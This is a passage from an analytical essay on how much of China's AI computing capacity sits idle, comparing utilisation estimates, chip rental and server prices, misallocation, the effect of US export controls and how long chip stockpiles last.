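| 20% to 30% | Four people who spoke to Reuters | Mainly centres backed by local governments; measure unknown | July 2025 |
| 36.8% | CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry | Hours of AI-chip time used, out of hours supplied | 2025 |
| About 30% | Inspur, a server maker | Average use of AI data centres | By mid-2026 |
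| Under 30% | A Tencent Cloud manager | Output of AI chips compared with their rated speed | Mid-2026 |
| 71.4% | Industry ministry | All computing facilities, AI and ordinary | June 2026 |

### One data centre, three percentages

At a conference in Shanghai in November 2026, Zheng Zheng, a manager at a local network company, proposed measuring a data centre by the share of its chips in racks, the share allocated to customers, and the share steadily completing productive tasks. Zheng thought the last measure should be the ultimate test, according to Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*.

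Suppose a centre owns 2,000 AI chips. Its engineers have installed 1,800 of them in working servers, and customers have signed contracts for 1,200. The customers are still adapting their software for 400 of those chips, which sit idle, and are running jobs on the other 800. Those 800 chips spend three eighths of their time waiting for data, for other chips or for somebody to restart a failed job, so they do as much work as 500 chips running without pause. The centre can report utilisation of 90%, 60% or 25%, depending on whether it counts chips installed, chips under contract or work done.

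Forty percent of the chips have no customers, but a journalist who hears the last figure may write that three quarters have none. The centre loses work equal to that of 1,500 chips. It loses 200 chips' worth because it hasn't installed them, 600 because nobody has rented them, and 700 on chips that customers already pay for. The remedies also differ, since finding more customers would not recover any of the 700.

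Engineers who train models often use a stricter measure, the arithmetic a cluster performs as a share of its chips' theoretical maximum. *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (CAICT, 2025) rates 40% to 50% as fairly good. Operators may therefore report that a cluster uses less than half of its capacity even when it trains models day and night and has no room for another job.

### Where the low figures come from

The claim that up to 80% of capacity is unused reached many English readers in March 2025 through MIT Technology Review. ChinAI's *New-type AI Storage Research Report (Part 2)* quotes the original sentence, which credits two Chinese outlets, Jiazi Guangnian and 36Kr, with reporting that "up to 80% of China's newly built computing resources remain unused". The sentence does not cite a survey, give a date or define "unused". AIwire repeated the figure that month, crediting only "Chinese news outlets".

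By 2026 JPMorgan was citing an estimate that up to 80% of China's data centres might be idle. The Shanghai news site Guancha (2026), in *中国算力过剩是个伪命题*, objected that a single figure for web hosting, cloud computing and AI training makes little sense. JPMorgan's number probably came from the same two outlets, in which case the wording had changed from "newly built computing resources" to "data centres". The original claim supports only the view that some new centres were nearly empty in early 2025.

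New data centres are also the most likely to be empty, and China's AI computing capacity nearly tripled in the year to June 2026. If it grew at a steady rate, about 40% of the capacity in June 2026 was less than six months old. Even if every chip was put to use after six months and then ran without a break, only about 60% of capacity would have been in use at that point.

Reuters attributed its range of 20% to 30% to four unnamed people, in an article published by Malay Mail about the glut of centres backed by local governments. Reuters doesn't specify what they were measuring, and they may all have been repeating one industry estimate. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn’t enough* gives the same range for some western data centres and contrasts it with an official target of at least 60%. Such targets in China usually refer to filled racks. If this one does, a centre could meet it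 with every chip idle.

The figure below 5% refers to use of central processing units, the ordinary processors that run websites and databases, in privately held servers, not to use of AI chips. *Tech war*, Pan's October 2024 article in the South China Morning Post, took it from a cloud computing report by the State Information Centre, which is affiliated with the NDRC. Companies typically buy enough of these servers to cover their busiest hour, so low average use is normal and is a good argument for renting from a shared cloud. The figure is easy to misread because Pan's article is mostly about a glut of AI data centres.

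CAICT's estimate has the clearest definition. According to Huxiu's *警惕算力泡沫*, CAICT estimates that data centres supplied about 3.8 billion card-hours (one card-hour is one chip for one hour) of AI computing in 2025, and customers used 1.4 billion, or 36.8%. Both 郭 and Economic Daily (2026), in *“算力荒”“算力躺”并存怎么破*, present this as the national utilisation rate.

CAICT's count almost certainly doesn't cover all of China's AI chips. About 434,000 chips running all year would supply 3.8 billion card-hours, but China's market for AI accelerators exceeded 2.7 million units in 2024 alone, according to an estimate by the research firm IDC cited in CAICT's report. The count probably covers mainly chips that centres offer to outside customers and omits most of those that companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba use themselves. A manager at Tencent's cloud business told the Shanghai conference that rental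 made up about 5% of China's computing supply, which is consistent with that explanation.

Zhang Jin of Tencent Cloud calculated "under 30%" differently. In Zhang's formula, chips run at 60% of their rated speed on average and carry half of a full load, which gives 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. This figure, CAICT's and Inspur's don't measure the same thing, although Huxiu treats them as independent confirmation that 70 of every 100 yuan spent on computing are wasted. If the chips in CAICT's count also ran at 60% of their rated speed, their productive use would be about 22%. CAICT regards 40% to 50% of theoretical speed as fairly good for training, so nobody could recover all of the missing 70%.

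### A rough national average

A national average of 30% is also hard to reconcile with what large companies report. According to Huxiu, Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, told investors that almost no cards in its cloud servers were idle. Cloud companies hold about a quarter of the market. If customers have reserved 90% of the cloud companies' chips, the rest of the market would have to average 10% for the national figure to be 30%. Yet most state-owned and western centres with around a thousand chips, which are among the weakest, reach 25% to 45%, according to 郭.

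If utilization is instead 90% at the cloud companies, 60% at the state telecoms companies, and 35% everywhere else, the average weighted by market share is about 56%. The 60% is a guess, and market share is a rough proxy for the number of chips. Still, it seems more plausible that a little under half of China's AI chip time has no user than that 70% has none.

The industry ministry's 71.4% figure, reported in Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026), doesn't establish how much AI capacity is idle, because it covers ordinary data centres as well as AI ones and the article doesn't define it. If the ministry counted filled racks, the chips inside them could be used far less than the figure suggests.

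### Empty buildings and idle chips

Reports of empty data centres are often about the buildings. Everlyn and colleagues, of SemiAnalysis, mapped more than 1,000 facilities across China, belonging to over 60 operators, with more than 24 gigawatts of capacity. Published estimates of the total differed fifteenfold, so the same usage could be 75% of the smallest estimate and 5% of the largest. Counting planned projects may be one source of confusion. The 24 gigawatts exclude about 20 gigawatts of projects with delivery dates and another 30 that developers have announced, and including them would roughly triple the count.

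Everlyn and colleagues report that Chinese developers are building and filling AI data centres remarkably fast, and they call it lazy to assume that the country's data centres are simply empty. But they also confirm that vacancy is high and that developers compete heavily on price. They attribute this partly to the industry's history of renting space to many small customers, at a time when American developers were already building huge campuses for a few large ones.

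Old data center halls can be hard to convert for AI use. China's official "standard rack" supplies 2.5 kilowatts, but the eight H200s in a typical server can together draw 5.6 kilowatts, not counting the server's other parts. A hall built for web servers may need new power lines and cooling before an AI company can use it. Until then, it can be half empty in a city where AI companies are looking for space, even though no AI chips are idle.

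Huxiu describes a computing park in western China whose new hall has room for 100,000 Chinese AI chips but is less than 20% full. The empty places waste floor space and cooling equipment, but they would mean wasted chips only if the owner had already bought the chips and left them uninstalled. Sinnet, a listed data-centre company, installed 26,000 racks in 2025, the most in its history. Only about 60% of all its racks were occupied, and it lost about 759 million yuan that year.

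A centre can have both empty racks and idle servers. Guancha, citing Science and Technology Daily, describes a centre in a western city designed for about 1,000 chips. Less than half of its rack space was filled, and the installed servers were less than 30% utilised, so it was using less than 15% of its planned capacity. It cost more than 30 million yuan a year to run. Each hour of useful chip time therefore cost at least 23 yuan (about $3.40), more than the $2.74 hourly rental price of an H100 in October 2026.

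### Vacancy and chip use in other countries

Data-centre vacancy is much lower in North America. 郭 puts it at about 1%, with tenants already signed up for 95% of the capacity under construction. kdwalmsley, in *"Experts" wrong again*, cites the property firm CBRE for vacancy rates of 6.7% worldwide and 1% in Atlanta.

郭 compares North America's 1% vacancy rate with China's 36.8% rate of chip use, which makes the gap look larger than it is. The North American figure covers only space or power without a tenant, and a tenant's chips may also be idle. Sinnet's figure of 40% for unoccupied racks is a closer comparison, as is the 29% that the industry ministry's figure would imply if it counted racks. The gap is still wide, which is unsurprising because so many Chinese data centres were built before they had customers.

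No other country appears to have a published national average for chip use to compare with China's, but individual clusters offer some comparison. Meta reported reaching 38% to 43% of its chips' theoretical speed when it trained its largest Llama 3 model in 2024, close to what CAICT considers fairly good. 宇航猿 (2026) claims in *都在说缺算力，90% 的 AI 芯片却被「浪费」了？* that the world's most expensive waste is inside its smartest companies. The 90% of AI chips described as wasted in that title presumably includes the gap between actual and theoretical speed, and not only idle chips, since the same companies limit what their users can do.

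### Clusters too small or too slow for training

CAICT estimates that training a model with more than 100 billion parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) takes a cluster of about 10,000 advanced chips. Smaller centres can run models for users or adapt an existing model of up to roughly ten billion parameters to a particular industry.

According to CAICT, this kind of adaptation makes up 90% of training cases, but the initial training of a large model takes 90% to 99% of the computing used to train it. The small centres are competing for many customers who each need little computing.

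Slow links between chips make a cluster less useful than its size suggests. Suppose each step of training takes one second of arithmetic and then a quarter of a second for the chips to exchange results, so they calculate 80% of the time. If the links are a quarter as fast, the exchange takes a full second and the chips spend half their time waiting. Guancha argues that a badly linked cluster of 1,000 chips may do less than a well-tuned one of 200. The larger cluster would have to waste more than four fifths of its potential, which is extreme but not impossible when the scheduling is also poor.

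Operators could in principle combine small clusters. China Unicom trained a model across sites 300 kilometres apart and kept more than 95% of the computing power of a single cluster, according to CAICT. China Mobile reached more than 98% in a similar test with a 70-billion-parameter model. Both companies own long-distance networks and ran the tests on advanced equipment, which few county governments could match.

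Size can't fully explain the idle capacity. 郭 reports that centres with 10,000 chips or more have usually filled over 70% of their racks, but their servers are only 25% to 40% utilised. The best centres with around a thousand chips reach 60% to 85%, because their customers run a mixture of training and inference. Small centres should also benefit as demand moves towards inference. In *智能算力服务研究报告* (2026), CAICT expects inference to grow from less than 30% of computing demand to more than 70%.

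### Software that runs on one chip and not another

A customer whose model runs on Nvidia's chips can't easily move the model to idle Chinese chips. CAICT's 2026 report describes large costs for rewriting and adapting code when a company changes chip brands. Pan cites a former manager at the AI company SenseTime, who said Chinese GPUs worked only with certain models, so a company that wanted to use a foreign model needed Nvidia cards. Officials had still quietly told many government-backed centres to prefer Chinese hardware.

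郭 finds that centres with Nvidia or Huawei chips run at close to full load and have fully booked their new capacity, while most centres with lesser-known GPUs are idle. The problem seems to be weak software and support from the smaller makers more than Chinese origin, since Huawei's chips are also Chinese. In *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, Liang (2026) similarly attributes the underuse of low-end and mid-range chips to incompatible software, poor scheduling and weak coordination between supply and demand.

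Combining brands in a single training job is harder still, and can even reduce output. Suppose a centre has 500 chips that each do 10 units of work a second and 500 that each do 4. If an engineer divides the job equally, the fast chips must wait for the slow ones at every step, so all 1,000 chips together do 4,000 units a second, less than the 5,000 the fast chips would do alone. Giving the slow chips less work could raise the total to as much as 7,000, but only if software made for different chips can exchange results quickly and stay in step. A centre that can't manage this may do better to leave the slow chips out or use them for separate inference jobs.

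### Distance and the time of day

According to market estimates that 郭 cites, western China has 32.6% of the country's AI computing capacity but only about 11% of the demand, while the east has 55.9% of the capacity and 74% of the demand. If national demand equalled national capacity but no work could move between regions, about 78% of capacity would still be in use, and nearly all the idle capacity would be in the west. The regional mismatch therefore matters, but it can't by itself explain utilisation of 30%.

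Some computing work can also be done far from its users. Light takes about 15 milliseconds to travel through 3,000 kilometres of optical fibre, roughly the distance from eastern Xinjiang to Shanghai, so a round trip takes about 30 milliseconds. CAICT puts the acceptable delay at about 50 milliseconds for a chatbot, 100 for a robot's speech and 200 for generating images or video. A good direct line would be fast enough for many of these jobs, but not for self-driving cars that need an answer within a few milliseconds.

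郭 reports delays of up to 100 milliseconds between some regions and Shanghai. Distance accounts for only part of a delay that long. Much of the rest presumably comes from indirect routes and busy equipment, which better networks could fix. The Strategist reports that many remote areas also lacked enough fibre to move large volumes of data, so operators had to pay more for transmission, which reduced the savings from cheap electricity. Irene and Nick, in *“Eastern Data, Western Compute” is Fake*, think Beijing is already backing away from its promise to move data centres west.

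Even a well-located centre has idle chips when demand falls. Suppose a chatbot needs 1,000 chips for the eight busiest hours of the day and 400 for the other sixteen. A company that owns 1,000 chips will use 60% of its capacity on average. It could use the idle chips for work that can wait, such as training or processing video overnight, and CAICT reports that some centres do this. But Zheng pointed out that computing power, unlike electricity, is not cheaper at night, so customers have little reason to move their work to those hours.

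### Operators without the skill to run large jobs

Chips can also sit idle because their owner doesn't know how to use them. Economic Daily describes projects whose staff were unfamiliar with the chips' basic software libraries. Utilisation stayed low for a long time, until the chip supplier sent a technical team to tune the system on site and raised it above 80%. The chips, building and location presumably stayed the same, so most of the idleness there came from a lack of skill.

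Tom's Hardware reports that engineers with the relevant experience were rare, and that many executives relied on middlemen who inflated their projections. The Strategist notes that western centres struggled to attract skilled workers. Zheng suggested that customers judge a centre by the number of days between signing a contract and running their first production job reliably. This measure would identify centres that have modern chips but take months to get a customer's software working.

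Tom's Hardware reports that some companies built data centres to get cheap electricity, then sold it back to the grid at a profit. Better engineers would not have increased the use of the chips in those centres.

Some small or remote centres are heavily used. CAICT reports that the one in Lichuan, a mountain city in Hubei province, began offering DeepSeek's models in February 2025 and was more than 80% full within three months. It was not a large cluster or close to a major technology hub, but it filled up by offering local schools, hospitals, government offices and the tourism industry models they could use straight away. A centre in Ningbo, on the east coast, has used more than 80% of its capacity since it opened in January 2023, with just over 40 customers. CAICT chose both centres as success stories, so they aren't typical.

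## Whether the chips are inefficiently allocated

China's chips are inefficiently allocated if moving some of them to other users, or using them at other times, would increase the total useful computing done by Chinese users. Moving chips from America to China might also increase the world's useful computing, but the controls are meant to prevent such transfers.

### Two users and 100 chips

Suppose two companies use chips equally well, and each one's output is the square root of the number of chips it has. Four chips produce 2 units of output and nine produce 3. Each extra chip adds less than the one before because a company does its most valuable work first.

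| How 100 chips are divided | Total output | Loss compared with an even split |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 14.1 | None |
| 90 and 10 | 12.6 | 11% |
| 35 and 35, with 30 idle | 11.8 | 16% |
| 63 and 7, with 30 idle | 10.6 | 25% |

When one company has 90 chips and another has 10, an extra chip would add about three times as much output at the smaller company. If the two could trade freely, the smaller one would keep buying or renting chips until each had 50. So if a large gap persists between what two users would pay for the same chip, something is probably stopping them from trading.

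Leaving 30% of the chips idle reduces output by only 16%, because the companies give up their least valuable work. The market shares and likely utilisation of the main types of owner imply that roughly 44% of China's AI chip time has no user. If so, the same formula gives an output loss of 25%.

The formula suits inference better than training. If a model takes at least 60 chips to train, two companies with 50 chips each cannot train one, but a company with 90 of those 100 chips can. ByteDance's large share of China's chips is therefore not in itself a sign of inefficiency, but scattering chips across hundreds of small data centres may be.

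Moving chips to another date usually means buying them later, which the break-even rule covers. The threat of a cut-off is a reason to own chips early, but it doesn't justify leaving them switched off.

### How economists measure misallocation

Hsieh and Klenow (2009) applied similar reasoning to whole industries in *Misallocation and Manufacturing TFP in China and India*. They used records of individual factories to estimate how much each would gain from a little more labour or capital, and found sizeable gaps between Chinese factories in the same narrow industry compared with those in the United States. They calculated that Chinese manufacturers would produce 30% to 50% more with the same resources if workers and machines moved from the factories that gained little to those that gained a lot, until the gaps shrank to American levels.

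The known weakness of this method is that a gap can appear even when resources are allocated efficiently. Investors demand a higher return from a risky factory, and two machines that look the same in the accounts may differ in quality. Hsieh and Klenow also assume that a factory with twice the inputs makes twice the output, which is doubtful for AI training.

The chip rental market has gaps of this kind. In *AI淘金潮下，算力租赁到底有多赚钱？*, 高 (2026) interviewed a server dealer, under the pseudonym Ian, who turns away AI start-ups with a few dozen employees. He prefers large games companies that sign long leases, because banks will lend against those leases. A start-up might get more out of each chip than a games company does and still be unable to rent any, but part of that gap in returns would reflect the risk that the start-up fails and stops paying.

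It is also hard to tell whether the largest companies keep too many chips for themselves. TechPowerUp, summarising a Financial Times article, reports that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance had become less willing to rent out their AI servers and that observers believed they were hoarding chips. Local governments responded by offering start-ups computing vouchers worth $140,000 to $280,000. But the three companies reportedly kept the servers because they needed them for their own work. If so, giving the chips to start-ups would have displaced that work, and total output might not have risen.

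### What chips have cost since the boom

Prices are better evidence than complaints, because somebody has to pay them. The table gives the most useful Chinese figures.

| Date | What was for sale or rent | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Height of the boom, about 2023–24 | One H100 on the black market | Up to 200,000 yuan |
| Height of the boom | Monthly rent of a server with eight H100s | About 180,000 yuan |
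| March 2025 | Monthly rent of the same kind of server | 75,000 yuan |
| June 2026 | Monthly rent of an H100 server around Beijing | 65,000 yuan |
| November 2026 | Monthly rent of an H100 server around Beijing | 96,000 yuan |
| October 2025 | An H200 server with eight chips | About 2 million yuan |
| October 2026 | An H200 server with eight chips | Over 6 million yuan |

The figures up to March 2025 come from MIT Technology Review's investigation, as summarised by TechSpot. Chip prices had also fallen by then, but the investigation gives no figure. Xiao Li, the contractor turned project manager, said everyone seemed to be selling and few were buying. The 2026 rents come from 中财网's *AI算力持续短缺 算力租赁行业量价齐升* (2026), which relies on unnamed research notes. The server sizes, regions and contract lengths may therefore differ, so a small change between two rows means little. The fall of nearly 60%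 by early 2025 and the later rise of almost half are too large to dismiss. The H200 prices come from one person who spoke to Reuters, as AsiaOne reported, and the 2025 price is calculated as a third of the 2026 one.

H100 rents in China fell during this period, even though the United States had banned sales of the chip there throughout. Smugglers and early buyers had brought in more chips than customers wanted to rent at the old price. If the ban had been the main influence on rents, they should have risen as Chinese demand grew and supply stayed restricted. Older chips had become cheap to rent too. GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China* cites a Financial Times report that a server with eight A100s rented for $6 an hour in China and about $10 in the United States, so China was hardly short of that kind of computing at the time.

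Rents later recovered worldwide. The investment firm a16z found that by October 2026 the H200 cost 143% more to rent than in January, according to 快科技's *英伟达H200租赁价暴涨143%* (2026). Most rents had reached a low in the first quarter and rebounded in April and May. American customers faced the same increase, so the export controls cannot explain most of it.

Some Chinese customers had to pay more even after signing a contract. National Business Daily reported in *需求井喷 高端算力服务大单频现* that 行云科技, a listed company, agreed in April to supply computing services and by July had raised the price by 79%, or 2.88 billion yuan.

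Yet H100 rents around Beijing were still no higher than abroad. At 6.7 yuan to the dollar, a rent of 96,000 yuan a month is about $2.45 an hour for each chip, while the average transaction in an October index was $2.74. This is surprising for a country with a severe shortage. The most likely explanation is that Chinese companies could rent chips in Malaysia and elsewhere, so few would pay much more at home.

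The US rule of November 2026 restricted that alternative, and rents in China and the United States then began to diverge. *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reported that the rent for Nvidia's B300 rose by nearly 10% in China between mid-November and early December. In the United States it fell from $7.72 an hour in October to $7.19 in late November. The periods don't match exactly, and a few weeks of prices are limited evidence, but this is the clearest sign in the rental data of an effect from the controls rather than from worldwide demand.

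Purchase prices differ far more between the two countries. The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China* reported in April 2026 that the price of a B300 server had nearly doubled, to about 7 million yuan, because of strong demand and a crackdown on smuggling. By October, sellers in Shenzhen were asking more than 17 million yuan for a server with a US factory price of about $550,000, according to 财经杂志's *倒卖B300*. Ferreira (2026) reported in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* that the markup had reached five to six times the US price by late November.

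These are asking prices, and many speculators have entered the trade. 财经杂志 describes restaurant owners, gold dealers and beauticians trying to broker B300s. One broker, 周子杰, went to Shenzhen to find servers and had closed no deals after two months. The one seller who had a server in stock would sell it only if the buyer also committed to about eight more for later delivery.

The H200's price also looks high compared with its rent. Ian told 高 that an H200 server rents to Chinese customers for at most 105,000 yuan a month. A buyer who paid 6 million yuan would need at least 57 months to earn the money back, even with no running costs and no empty days. Ian considers 30 to 36 months normal. Anyone paying 6 million must expect rents to rise further, hope to resell the server, or need their own chips rather than rented ones, so rents are the better guide to what chips are worth in use.

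### When the rebound vindicates a purchase

Suppose a company bought an H200 server for 2 million yuan in October 2025 and left it in its crate for a year. With interest at 8% and storage and failures at 5%, the server had cost it 2.26 million yuan by October 2026, when similar servers were on offer for more than 6 million. The company was right to buy the server. But if a customer would have paid 60,000 yuan a month for it, the company should have rented it out, because leaving it unused meant giving up 720,000 yuan. The higher rents rose, the larger this loss became.

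Many real buyers have done well. 王岩, who runs the computing business of a company in Sichuan, told 高 that investors who bought advanced servers cheaply in 2024 and 2025 had expected to recover their money in three to five years but now needed only about two. 王岩 thinks those investors have made the most among companies in the rental business. 王岩's own GPU business earned a margin of only 5% to 10%, because chip prices had risen faster than rents.

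Even people who bought at the peak could recover their costs if they kept their chips busy. Eight H100s at 200,000 yuan each cost 1.6 million yuan. Renting out the server full-time at 75,000 yuan a month would repay that in 21 months, leaving aside the rest of the server and the running costs. If the server is rented only 30% of the time, repayment takes nearly six years, or more than four and a half at November's monthly rent of 96,000 yuan. For the owner of a mostly idle centre, finding customers matters much more than the rise in rents.

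A good result doesn't prove that the decision was good. A technology company that bought chips because it expected supplies to tighten judged correctly, but a county government was lucky if it bought the same chips to meet an investment target.

Some chips have not benefited from the rebound, but a chip's age seems to matter less than one might expect. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reports that the price of five-year-old A100 servers had tripled by June 2026, to as much as $82,000. Buyers were even repurposing gaming cards. 王岩 considers consumer cards such as Nvidia's 4090 and 5090 good enough for inference, so small rental companies can still use them.

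Meanwhile, many newer chips from Chinese makers other than Huawei stayed idle, largely because of their weak software. 高 reports that some people in the industry also said universities and state-owned companies bought Chinese chips mostly to comply with policy. Buyers who need a certificate of compliance more than computing power have little reason to keep their chips busy. A general rise in demand does little to get such chips used, so purchases that looked wasteful in early 2025 probably still do.

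### What developers said about the shortage

Chinese developers complained of too little computing power while many local centres stood half empty. In August 2025 Tencent said it had enough chips for training, but in November it said its capital spending for the year would be lower than planned because the supply of AI chips was limited. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said that month that the company could not install servers fast enough to keep up with growing customer demand. In December DeepSeek wrote in its technical report on V3.2 that the model's knowledge of the world was narrower than that of the leading closed models because DeepSeek had used less computing power to train it.

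The complaints grew stronger after the November 2026 rule. Martin Lau of Tencent said it "sets everyone back in China" (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026, *Jensen Huang is back, but China's AI chip crunch is far from over*). Wu said that Alibaba might scale back its long-term target for expanding data centres. *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026) presents this warning as less definite, because Alibaba was still working out what the rule would mean. Both companies had good reason to worry, since data centres abroad supplied roughly 30% of the AI computing available to Chinese companies.

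Benjamin Ho, an analyst at Maybank, told Kok and colleagues that buyers such as DeepSeek were waiting more than a year for the latest chips. Ho expected Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba to cope best because they had invested early in hardware and data centres at home. Start-ups such as Moonshot AI and MiniMax would have to rent from those rivals. Stockpiling can therefore be sensible for each large company and still leave chips badly distributed, if the start-ups would have done more with them.

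Executives have an interest in blaming export controls for a late model, since a chip shortage is less embarrassing than a mistake by their own engineers. Money is also short. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's founder said the company could not afford to train the largest models. Logan Wright of the research firm Rhodium Group thinks financing will probably matter more than chips in the long run. Rhodium expects 13 listed Chinese companies to spend 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) on AI infrastructure in 2026, while revenue from their AI laboratories covers less than 8% of that.

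However, the shortage of money is partly due to the shortage of chips, which raises their price. If a server costs five times as much in Shenzhen as in California, the same budget buys a fifth as many. *China's AI data center token costs hinge on access to advanced GPUs* (Huang, 2026) cites an analysis by the magazine Caijing that called restricted access to advanced chips the most critical cost burden for Chinese data centres.

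Estimates of the total gap between supply and demand are rough. China Money Network's *China's Struggle to Reduce Dependency on Nvidia Amid AI Chip Shortage* (2026) puts the supply of Chinese AI chips in 2026 at 3.5 million and demand at more than 5 million. These figures don't reflect how much the chips differ in performance, and inflated orders may have exaggerated demand.

According to CAICT figures that 高 cites, demand for AI computing in China grew by 417% in a year while supply grew by 128%. If customers had been using 30% of capacity at the start, and the new demand could run on any chip, they would have been using about 68% a year later. But estimates of average utilisation were still around 30% in mid-2026. Either a large part of the new demand could not use the idle chips, or CAICT's demand figure includes computing that customers wanted but did not buy. Both are probably true to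 some extent, in which case computing power was scarce even though many chips were idle.

### Dividing the blame between four causes

Four causes could account for the misallocation, and each left a different kind of chip unused.

| Cause | Clearest example | Size of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Threat of new US rules | H20s that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent bought early in 2025 | Small and brief |
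| Local-government incentives | Centres built before they had customers | Large and lasting |
| Beijing's import limits | H200s stored in Hong Kong | Large while it lasts |
| Misjudged demand | Centres designed for training when customers wanted inference | Large in early 2025, smaller since for good chips |

The big technology companies bought early because of the threat of US rules, but they had work for most of the chips. The three companies' H20 reserve amounted to at most two to three months of use. The market shares and utilisation rates behind the rough national average imply that cloud companies own only about 6% of the idle capacity, the state telecoms companies 25%, and local platforms, specialist firms and others 69%. The utilisation rates are partly guesses, but under any reasonable rates cloud companies would still own only a small share of the idle capacity.

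Local subsidies, cheap loans and investment targets better explain the 69%. TechSpot adds that officials hoped such projects would advance their careers and were looking for new sources of growth after the pandemic.

Misjudged demand is harder to separate from those incentives, because the people who responded to them often misjudged demand too. Some of the judgements were reasonable at the time. In 2023 more than a hundred Chinese companies wanted to train large models, and an H100 server rented for about 180,000 yuan a month. At that rent, an investor who kept the server busy could recover even the black-market price of the chips in nine months. Customers then moved from training to inference, and Tom's Hardware reports that many data centres were out of date before they were fully running. American investors also misjudge demand, but they usually lose their own money, so they are more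 likely to stop.

Some owners in early 2025 left their centres idle rather than run them at a loss. That may have been efficient for a remote centre with few customers and a large staff, but probably not for a single good server. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, so its electricity costs roughly 4,400 yuan a month at 0.6 yuan per kilowatt-hour. An owner who had already paid for the server would gain from renting it to almost anyone, even at a fraction of the going rent of 75,000 yuan a month.

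Beijing's import limits have been expensive, though they affect only one product. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would fill 75,000 servers, which could earn about 7.9 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) a month at Ian's top rent of 105,000 yuan per server. The true loss is smaller, because so many servers would push rents down and the owners would need to find space and power for them. This is still the clearest failure of the test, since the chips work, customers want them, and the main obstacle is permission. Beijing accepts the loss in the hope that its own chipmakers will grow faster. If they do, their later output might make up for the computing lost now, but it is too early to tell.

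### Whether the idleness would exist without the controls

Jimmy Goodrich, a technology adviser to the research organisation RAND, blames the idle centres largely on inexperienced companies and local governments that joined the rush and built facilities unsuited to current needs. On this view, most of the idleness would exist even if the United States had not restricted chip exports. China's earlier glut of solar panels supports this view, as does the fall in rents, which would not have dropped by more than half if chips were scarce. According to AIwire, Goodrich expects the state to hand idle facilities to more capable operators. That would raise output without new imports.

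The reply is that the controls did much of their damage indirectly. They helped raise the price of an H100 to 200,000 yuan, and high prices attracted speculators who knew little about computing. Without the controls, more local centres would also have bought Nvidia chips, and those centres would have found customers in the 2026 rebound. Liang's account of scarce advanced chips alongside idle weaker ones fits this reply well.

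The controls also make it harder to correct a bad allocation, so a server can stay with the wrong owner for a long time. In an ordinary market, the owner of an idle Nvidia server would advertise it and sell it to the highest bidder. Sources told Reuters that many Chinese technology companies avoid holding Nvidia hardware directly on their books for fear of US sanctions, according to The Standard. Sellers of smuggled servers hide behind chains of brokers, and 财经杂志 found buyers and sellers so worried about fraud that neither would be the first to prove it could complete the deal.

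Goodrich's explanation probably holds for most of the idle chips in data centres, even under assumptions that favour the reply. Suppose that half the idle capacity at local platforms, specialist firms and other small owners consists of chips that customers avoid, and that all of those chips would have been in use if they had been Nvidia chips. The controls would then account for about 35% of all idle installed capacity, or about 40% if they also caused all the idleness at the cloud companies.

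Beijing, not Washington, is keeping the chips in Hong Kong off the mainland, but four years of American restrictions gave it a strong reason to distrust American suppliers. If Nvidia had been free to sell its best chips in China since 2022, Chinese officials might still have favoured Huawei, but they would have found it harder to justify turning away hardware that Chinese companies were asking for.

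## How long a stockpile delays the effect of the controls

Chips already in Chinese data centres keep running after a ban, so the shortage builds gradually. Companies with spare chips can keep adding computing capacity until those chips are all in use. Meanwhile, competitors abroad install newer chips that do more work for the same electricity.

### How long a reserve lasts

Suppose a company runs 100 chips and its needs triple every year at a steady pace. It is now buying chips at a rate of about 110 a year, and that rate is rising. It also has 110 spare chips, which is one year's purchases at today's rate. If a ban now stops all deliveries, the company has enough chips until it needs 210, which takes about 0.67 years, or eight months. The spare chips don't last a full year because the company's purchases would have kept growing.

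In general, let g be the continuous growth rate of needs (not the fall in chip prices, which g stood for in the break-even rule). After t years the company needs e^(gt) times as many chips as today. Its purchases are running at g times the number of chips in use, so a reserve of one year's purchases is used up at the time T when

e^(gT) = 1 + g

which gives

T = ln(1 + g) / g

A reserve of s years' purchases lasts ln(1 + gs) / g years, where g is the continuous annual growth rate of needs. If needs triple every year, g is ln 3, or about 1.10, and a reserve of one year's purchases lasts the eight months given above.

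The best growth figure for China comes from official counts of its AI computing capacity. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao 2025) gives a total of 788 EFLOPS for June 2025 (one EFLOPS is a billion billion operations per second). A year later the total was 2,185 EFLOPS, 2.77 times as much. The research firm IDC had expected much slower growth, to 1,037 EFLOPS by the end of 2025 and 2,782 by 2028.

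| Assumed growth in needs | Yearly multiple | One year's purchases last | Three years' purchases last |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 12 months | 36 months |
| IDC's forecast for China, 2025–28 | 1.39 | 10 months | 25 months |
| Capital spending of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, to mid-2026 | Just over 2 | 9 months | 19 months |
| China's AI computing capacity, to June 2026 | 2.77 | 8 months | 16 months |
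| CAICT's estimate of growth in Chinese demand | 5.17 | 7 months | 13 months |

Everlyn and colleagues found that the three companies' combined capital expenditure more than doubled in a year, to $20 billion in the second quarter of 2026.

The growth rate makes little difference to a one-year reserve, which lasts seven to ten months at any of these rates. At China's recent growth rate, a reserve three times as large lasts only twice as long. The H20s that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent held in April 2025, at most two to three months' supply, would have lasted nearly that long, because needs don't grow much in so short a time.

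The same reasoning applies to installed chips without users. If 44% of China's AI chip time is idle, the rough average from an earlier section, and customers could use all of it, the idle capacity would cover about seven months of growth at the recent pace. Even if 70% were idle, it would cover only about 14 months. Both estimates are too high, because many of the idle chips have poor software or slow links.

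### What the formula leaves out

Chip failures shorten the period only slightly. If 5% of chips fail each year, a one-year reserve runs out less than two weeks sooner. Failures matter more once the reserve is in use, because total capacity then starts to shrink.

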